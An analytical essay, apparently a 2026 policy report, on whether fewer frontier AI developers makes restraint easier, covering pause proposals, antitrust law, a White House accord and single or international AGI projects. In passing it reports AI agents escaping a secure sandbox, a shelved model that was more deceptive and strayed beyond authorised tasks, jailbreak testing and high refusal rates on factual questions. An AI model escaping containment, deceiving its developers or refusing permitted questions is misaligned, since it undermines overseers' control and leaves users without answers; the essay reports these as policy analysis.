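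An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 at Google DeepMind (about 2 per cent). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. thezvi noticed that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing.

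Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories had understated the danger. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research ran out of control, instead of an option to "buy time". Many of the signatories would probably not have signed that version. The milder request they did sign left hard questions unanswered, including which work to slow, by how much and who would decide.

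### Amodei's essay and the replies

Five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on every frontier developer to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate the framework themselves, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators still wanted governments to regulate, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

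Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on Saturday 12 September, and gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

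The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

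Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei acknowledged that the second raised legal difficulties and would need government support.

The plan was milder than the pause that Anthropic had discussed in June. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, which would "still seem fast". In 2023 he had seen little use for extra time, but he had come to think that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks.

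Altman and Musk both quickly responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). By 14 September, *Hey Dario* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026), which strongly opposed the idea, complained that OpenAI, xAI and Hassabis's Google DeepMind had all joined Amodei.

Altman said the same day that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust (competition) law. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports both statements. The three leading developers had therefore started talking before Amodei's essay appeared. This partly supports the idea that a small group can begin negotiations easily, since three companies can do so without an international conference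 or a trade association.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, and reports that the signatories left open turning them into law.

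The accord was not a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits can discourage carelessness, but as Gan argued about the accord, they leave the companies with as much to gain from speed as before.

The group that signed was also twice as large as the one that had been holding talks. It included Nvidia, which mainly sells AI chips and so gains when the other signatories build faster. The terms may have become weaker because more companies had to accept them, but the White House wanted faster AI development and might have sought much the same accord with three companies.

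The companies accepted their first firm deadlines in December. On 3 December the White House said that all six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, government officials will find it easier to learn how each one manages risk, which would help inspection more directly than restraint.

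In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believed that companies could build it safely.

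In June, Anthropic discussed a conditional pause by the companies, and by November its chief executive was asking Congress for speed limits. A law would bind even companies that never wanted a pact, so it would appeal to a developer worried about being the only one to slow down. But relying on a law postpones any firm limit until Congress acts.

### What the companies did

OpenAI's conduct came closest to matching the language about slowing down. Around 20 September, its agents escaped from a secure test environment again and it paused training for a second time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026). Days later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. Reuters' *OpenAI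 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

Google instead sped up its releases. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). An earlier model in that series, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October.

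OpenAI seemed to hold back while Google pressed on, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, holding back did OpenAI little harm. Its replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November and kept OpenAI among the leaders, which suggests that no rival was yet able to take a permanent lead. One case is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI might have lost more by releasing a model that deceived its customers.

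The number of releases is also only a rough measure of the speed of progress. Google could release four small improvements while another company trains one far more capable model and keeps it for internal use. Amodei worried most about AI speeding up AI research, which happens inside companies before any release. Outsiders can't tell from the number of product launches whether that work has slowed.

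Nor can anyone say that Google broke an agreement, because the leaders' public statements set no limit on the number of models, the size of training runs or the rate of improvement. A company could release a model every fortnight and still claim it had taken adequate time over each. Rivals can learn from a pact whether to trust one another only if its terms are specific enough to break. For example, they could agree not to let AI systems run a training project without human approval, and let the embedded evaluators check.

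### The missing comparison

We can't tell from 2026 how much the small number of frontier developers helped, because we can't rerun the year with twenty. The three leaders did begin talks within weeks of an event that alarmed them all. Twenty companies might have done the same through a trade association, or they might never have agreed on who should attend. In a laboratory experiment on sellers by Fonseca, Li and Normann, groups of six coordinated about as well as pairs when they could exchange messages.

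In a partly comparable case in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but as Felstead notes, no developer paused. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already among the leaders. Having few leading developers was therefore not enough to produce restraint in 2023, and the leaders' change of attitude by 2026 must have had other causes, most likely the break-in at Hugging Face and the speed of automated AI research.

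Interest in coordination also rose while the field was growing. The employees published their statement soon after several companies had caught up with the leaders. This counts against any simple rule that companies start to cooperate when their number falls. It doesn't show that having more rivals makes companies keener to cooperate, since new capabilities could have caused both changes.

The lack of a binding limit by December is also weak evidence against the restraint claim. Only twelve weeks had passed since Amodei's essay, and governments took years to agree on limits for CFCs. OpenAI's pauses give the claim little support. OpenAI stopped after its agents escaped, and it shelved a model that had failed the company's tests, but it might have done both however many rivals it had.

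A signed agreement with a measurable limit and evaluators inside each company would provide better evidence. Researchers could then look for cases where a developer gave up a training run it would otherwise have started, and ask whether it did so because of its rivals' promises.

### Why a pause can look like a cartel

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them.

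Agreements to limit output usually belong in the second group. If three oil refiners agree to produce less, the price of petrol rises, and the refiners can't defend the agreement by arguing that it made the air cleaner. A coordinated pause is similar in form, because competitors agree to stop developing or releasing products. A court that saw it as an ordinary output limit could rule it illegal without asking whether the AI models were dangerous.

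The rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a plan by American colleges to limit the number of their football games on television. The Court said output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to this one because sports teams need some agreement to have a league. The colleges still lost. AI companies could argue that their industry also needs some cooperation, but it is less obvious that they need it to offer a product.

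Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that lower prices would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition in their profession was too dangerous.

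AI companies can argue that their case is different. A client who hires an engineer can at least partly weigh a low price against the risk of a bad bridge, but someone who dies in a pandemic that an AI system helped start may never have bought anything from its developer. Felstead thinks a court might therefore treat a monitored pause triggered by tests more leniently. But a company's lawyers have to consider the chance that it won't. Losing could mean paying triple damages, and even a company that expected to win might spend years in court against customers and state attorneys general.

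These risks may already have limited cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

### How the design changes the risk

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed plan for a pause. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause development of similar models. They would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models met agreed safety standards.

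Suppose an OpenAI model proves able to plan an attack on a power grid. Under the scheme, Anthropic would have to stop work on a similar model even if its own tests had found no problem. This is useful for safety, because similar models may have the same ability and Anthropic's tests may have missed it. In antitrust terms, however, a failure at one company would have reduced its competitor's output.

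Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, from voluntary pauses to a legal requirement. The table lists the risk Felstead sees in each.

| Version | What starts a pause | What a developer can rely on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Nothing, as rivals may carry on | Low, because nobody has made an agreement |
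| Shared auditor | Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | The auditor's power to trigger pauses at rivals | Medium, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under set conditions | Rivals' promises and any penalties | High, because a court may see a plain output limit |
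| Legal duty | A law requires a pause after a failed test | Enforcement by the government | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Among the versions of a pause that need no new law, those that give a developer more reason to trust its rivals also expose it to more legal risk. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

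The law also favours an unreliable form of restraint, in which companies watch one another and slow down in parallel. This is lawful if they have not agreed to do it. In the laboratory markets, such silent cooperation worked best in pairs. Larger groups needed to talk, which creates the legal danger. Antitrust law may therefore make the number of developers matter more than it would if they could negotiate freely.

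A promise OpenAI made years ago in its charter raises a similar problem. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI is committed to stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would have to arrange the help with the other company, and Felstead thinks that arrangement might be an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how to judge whether they are close, so OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

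### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1. They want triple damages, a court order against the conduct and a jury trial, and they hope to represent other customers.

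The plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on public statements. According to Stan, they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay is the proposal, the other leaders' replies are the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is the confirmation. They have produced no internal documents or secret witnesses.

Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs respond that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to act. They treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

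The plaintiffs' complaint is about what the companies arranged among themselves. They say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to.

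Proving an agreement may be difficult. The leaders said that AI should slow down and that they were working together, but nobody announced what any company would stop doing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Lehane's remark gives plaintiffs more than parallel behaviour, but their case would also depend on what the companies did together. The three companies would have a good defence under the rule of reason if they compared ways to test for deception, but they would be in much greater trouble if they discussed when to release their next models.

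Harm to customers looks even harder to prove. The plaintiffs argue that the alleged pact made their subscriptions less valuable, so they would have to show that the companies would otherwise have offered better models. They sued less than a week after the essay, and OpenAI and Google both released stronger models over the next two months. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a model that customers lost because of the pact, but OpenAI can answer that it shelved the model because of its own test results.

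A court order forbidding the leading developers to coordinate may matter more than any damages, because it could end the attempt at a joint slowdown. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a jury finds that a pact made six months of service worth 5 per cent less. The damages would be $300 million, or $900 million after tripling. Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, could afford to pay that.

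The case had just begun when Stan described it on 20 September, and the allegations were untested. The companies can first try to end it by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. Even if they succeed, other customers or a state attorney general could bring a better-supported case, especially against companies that had signed a detailed pact.

### Three ways to make a pause lawful

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the Department of Justice and the FTC, which enforce antitrust law. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become head of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Companies could also ask the Department of Justice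 to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

Guidance would reassure companies about the federal agencies, but it would not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. It would not have prevented the four consumers from suing. Relying on informal encouragement from the White House is no safer. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could not easily claim that the government had forced it to slow down.

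Congress could go further with a narrow antitrust exemption. Felstead considers two existing laws as models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to allow time-limited pauses that are linked to specific dangers and reviewed through a public process. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

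These two laws would protect different things. An exemption based on the cybersecurity law could let OpenAI warn Anthropic about a dangerous capability, but it would not let them agree to stop work because of it. Amodei's proposed waiver for certain safety conversations has the same limitation. It might be a sensible first step, but companies would still need separate permission to make any promises they discussed.

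The third remedy is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near future. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. It would also bind developers that refused to join a pact. As with the minimum safety standard in the 2013 race model, restraint would depend much less on how many developers there were.

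### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Many critics think the companies have a selfish reason to want these changes. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up.

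Whether that would happen depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leaders are three months ahead of a challenger and all are progressing at the same speed. If only the leaders halve their speed, the challenger catches up after six months. If a law makes everyone halve their speed, the challenger stays equally far behind in capability but needs six months instead of three to cover that distance. An industry-wide speed limit would therefore help preserve the leaders' position, which a pact among the leaders alone would weaken.

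This makes the charge of crushing competitors stronger against Amodei's November proposal than against the earlier talks. A pact that covered only the leaders would be unlikely to crush their competitors. But the leaders would soon have a reason to ask the government to extend it to others, since they would have given up money to slow down and would otherwise lose their lead. Congress could reduce the problem by applying speed limits only to developers at the frontier, so that others could catch up before the limits affected them. More companies would then have dangerous capabilities, however. The choice of whether to exempt challengers is even harder if one of them releases open-weight models.

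Amodei answered a more general charge of regulatory capture in an August post quoted by Fortune (2026). He argued that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. That is a fair answer to people who treat all regulation as protection for incumbents, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule would protect Anthropic, and Anthropic is a poor judge of that.

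Dave Karpf, another critic, accepts that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, but doesn't trust them to solve the problem. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei was worried about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also attacks the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator invited by Anthropic can only report what it finds.

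The objection about penalties is strong. Evaluators without legal powers could still make a pact more credible, because a rival could respond to a bad report by ending its own restraint. But if all the companies preferred to go faster, nobody would have a reason to enforce the pact. Amodei's November proposal to put embedded evaluators into law could answer the objection if Congress attached real penalties.

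The suspicion about motives is less decisive. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs helped the ozone layer even though the company expected to profit from the substitutes. Anthropic might similarly gain from a slowdown that made a catastrophe less likely. In practice, it matters more whether someone other than the companies would set the terms, check compliance and decide when the terms should end.

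### The drawback of a small group

A pact is easier to arrange among a few developers, for some of the same reasons that a cartel is. Three leading developers can negotiate in one room, and each has few rivals to watch. They also control so much of the market that customers have few good alternatives if all three hold back. According to the formula for cartel stability, an agreement is more stable in a small group, whether it is to raise prices or to run more safety tests.

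To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, an antitrust court would have to look at whether the limits match a specific danger, whether an independent body checks them, and whether they end when the danger has passed. The number of members wouldn't distinguish them. Developers who wanted to show good faith could publish their terms and leave prices, sales and customers out of their discussions. Publication would help outsiders spot ordinary collusion, although the *Buist* plaintiffs have shown that public statements can also become evidence.

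A merger would avoid part of this difficulty. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, the combined company could delay all its models without an agreement with a competitor. Existing law may therefore make it easier for one developer to slow down than for two to agree to do so. But the merger would still need to pass antitrust review, and customers would permanently lose the competition between the two companies.

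## The case for and against a single project

If a smaller field makes developers more careful, a single developer should be the most careful. Armstrong and colleagues' advice to encourage mergers is consistent with this reasoning, and a single company could delay a model without making the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids. But no country has had all its frontier AI development in one organisation, so the evidence consists of analysts' arguments about what would probably happen, with very little measurement to support them.

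The fullest analysis comes from the research group Forethought, which considers merging all Western (by which it means mostly American) AGI projects, or closing all except the leader. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but it stresses that the overall effect is very unclear.

### Less racing at home

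The clearest benefit of a merger is that American developers would stop racing one another. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also blames the split between them for a race towards ever more powerful models. These are journalists' judgements, and we can't infer from them how much slower a single company would have moved.

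A single project could lose researchers to a new rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became a second leading developer. A government that merged the two companies would have to stop unhappy researchers from leaving to start another.

Forethought thinks the benefit of a single project may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and the fair comparison is with several regulated companies, since regulation could already have removed much of the pressure to cut corners. It admits it could be wrong about this, because good regulation is hard to write for such a new field.

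### How a longer lead could buy time

Merging the American projects would also affect the race with China. In Forethought's hopeful scenario, separate projects would reach superhuman AI moderately far ahead of China, but a merged project would pool the companies' chips and get there sooner. It could then spend the extra time on safety without losing first place. Speeding up early could therefore let the United States go more slowly later, when the systems are most dangerous.

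The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the response. In its starting scenario, the United States is 36 months from superhuman AI and China is three months behind.

| What happens | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 36 months | 39 months | 3 months |
| Merger cuts the American time by 25%, China doesn't respond | 27 months | 39 months | 12 months |
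| Same merger, China cuts its time by 10% | 27 months | 35 months | 8 months |
| Same merger, China also cuts its time by 25% | 27 months | 29 months | 2 months |
| Bureaucracy adds 5% to the American time, China doesn't respond | 38 months | 39 months | 1 month |

If both countries speed up by the same proportion, the gap between them shrinks too, and dangerous systems arrive nine months earlier. China would need to cut its time by about 23 per cent to cancel the benefit of the American merger.

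Forethought's best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. It says China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But China has so much less computing power than the United States that merging its companies might not let it keep up.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is now trying to win such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. But they think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Presenting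 a merger in those terms could provoke China into racing, which would make the merger useless.

Some of Forethought's critics support a merger for a different reason. They expect one large bureaucracy to make much slower progress than several competing companies, and they welcome the delay. This may be right, but it undermines the argument that a single project would gain time over China, because that argument assumes the project would be faster.

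A lead also helps only if the project uses it for safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a "healthy lead" would give the United States room to do extra safety work and then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would regard safety as an important goal. Forethought adds that a government that creates a project to beat China may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. This seems the weakest point in the case for a merger, because even a 12-month lead won't improve safety if the project's leaders refuse to pause.

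### Protecting models from theft

A developer whose model is stolen could lose its lead overnight. Forethought expects a single project to have stronger security than several companies, since it would have fewer systems to defend, more money and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might start earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than they did.

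Critics of Forethought reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose two companies each have a 5 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, and a third has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 37 per cent, and a single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. But a rule that brought the third company's risk down to 5 per cent would cut the combined risk to 14 per cent without a merger.

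Forethought thinks the American government could impose such a rule, but the critics doubt it would work. Forethought also expects a merger to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

### Who would check a single project

Forethought worries most about what the leaders of a single project could do with their power. They would have no Western rival with similar technology, and they wouldn't need to sell their best models to stay competitive. They would probably also work more closely with the government. A single project would not have to share the President's attention with other projects, so the project and the government would be less independent of each other.

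A single project could make a coup easier. One danger is a secret loyalty, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Rival developers have the expertise to discover this and a motive to expose it. With one project, fewer independent people would understand the technology well enough to detect a secret loyalty.

Inspection might suffer too. An inspector would have only one developer to visit, but a government that ran the project would be inspecting its own work. The Federal Aviation Administration deferred too much to Boeing even though Boeing was a private company rather than part of the government.

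Forethought considers safeguards the government could adopt, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, publishing the project's risk assessments, and barring it from lobbying or investing in the media. However, the project's overseers could later drop these rules, whereas a company with rivals must keep offering useful products to survive. Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

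The opposing view gives more weight to the risk of losing control of AI altogether. An AI's secret loyalty to a dictator matters only if people can still control what they build. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would halve that risk but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 8 per cent should oppose the merger, because it removes only four points, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should support the merger, because it removes 25. People who accept the urn argument, in which every extra project is another chance of disaster, tend to give a high estimate.

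Forethought doubts that a merger would come close to halving the risk, because China would still be racing. It says it has not modelled the trade-off, so its verdict depends on a judgement that critics can reasonably reject.

### Joint international projects

An international project could deal with the foreign rival that a Western merger leaves in place. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest version. Their consortium would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a global moratorium on development by everyone else.

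MAGIC most resembles the single team in the race models, which has no reason to hurry. Some supporters of a moratorium still oppose exempting MAGIC from it. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a system of that power, an international laboratory could lose control of it as easily as OpenAI could. MAGIC would at least have no deadline, so it could wait until it knew more. But it would have to persuade every capable country to give up its own projects. Rendall and colleagues compare such plans to the 1940s proposals for international control of atomic energy, and expect some of the same obstacles.

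Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a version that the US government might accept. It is based on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. China could join later, and countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the models and a share of the equity.

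The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need at least five other founders on its side, and any four founders could block a major decision.

Physical controls would support these rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures answer part of Forethought's earlier objection, because an American president couldn't cancel them just by signing an order. They might still fail if the United States seized the data centres or secretly kept a copy of the model.

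The project would begin by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. In return, the project could stop and start development later, and the proposal suggests that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. This relies on the argument about leads, so it has the same weakness if China refuses to join and speeds up.

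Forethought expects an international project to bring less racing and better security than regulated companies would, but also more concentrated power and less innovation. It tentatively prefers the international project. This is consistent with its doubts about a Western merger, because the American government would have to share control of an international project.

A joint project can also increase the number of developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with strong AI research other than the United States and China, could build frontier models. This might keep those countries from depending on American companies, but it would add another competitor unless existing developers joined.

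### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. This suggests another way to reach a single project. Several developers could check one another for most of the race, and their number would fall only near the end, when racing is most dangerous.

The promise formally still stands. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, the company kept it, along with the rest of the Charter, when it restructured in 2025. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But Euronews (2026) noticed that a new set of principles from April did not mention stepping aside, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. The omission doesn't cancel the Charter's promise, but it does suggest that OpenAI's leaders no longer give the idea much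 weight.

Altman's comments suggest an argument against a single project. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

Even in full force, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI would give the rival little to rely on, because the conditions are vague and OpenAI would judge whether they were met. OpenAI kept competing after Anthropic's model led a major public ranking in November 2026. This didn't break the promise, because nobody has shown that Anthropic is close enough to AGI to trigger it. A developer that hoped to slow down as it neared AGI would need a clearer trigger and someone other than OpenAI to judge whether it had been met.

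### What rivals contribute

Rival developers can make one another safer as well as more reckless. They may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. On hard factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o,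 GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

So the benefit was real but modest. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, although some of the test scenarios were new to it. Some comparisons were also unfair. In one test, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. And the companies tested models that people were already using, which is too late to prevent a dangerous release.

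Cooperation has been hard to sustain. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had almost agreed to further tests. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, they reached the contract stage but dropped the plan for unknown reasons.

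Ehsan suggests several obstacles to developers testing each other's models. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train an imitation at low cost. A written warning also creates a legal danger for a company that releases the model anyway. Elon Musk, who supports such tests, said that company's liability would be "enormous". These obstacles would be smaller if the law required every developer to take part, because none could avoid the warnings by staying out. Merging the companies would remove the obstacles, but the models would no longer have an independent tester.

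Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to set safety standards. It would operate without government oversight and could start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The labs' body would test models before release, which the 2025 exercise did not do. But the three companies may become lenient when they test one another.

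Independent evaluators could do much of this work even if there were only one developer. But that developer would control their access, and companies already try to use that power. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Reuters' finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators publish. When there are several developers, an evaluator can at least point to one that allows more. Evaluators of a single project couldn't make that comparison, so they would need a legal right to publish.

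Rivals also try different methods. In the 2025 tests, Claude tended to refuse when it was unsure, while OpenAI's models more often risked an answer. A single project might have chosen one approach early and never learned how well the other worked. Opponents of centralisation think funders of nuclear fusion made a similar mistake by backing one reactor design too heavily and neglecting better ones. Others reply that fusion was slow because the necessary materials did not exist, so its history is weak evidence for either side.

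### Is there a best number?

Each additional rival probably brings less benefit than the last. The first provides a check that didn't exist before, while an eighth adds little to the checks the other seven provide. But in the 2013 race model, the first rival also adds the most risk.

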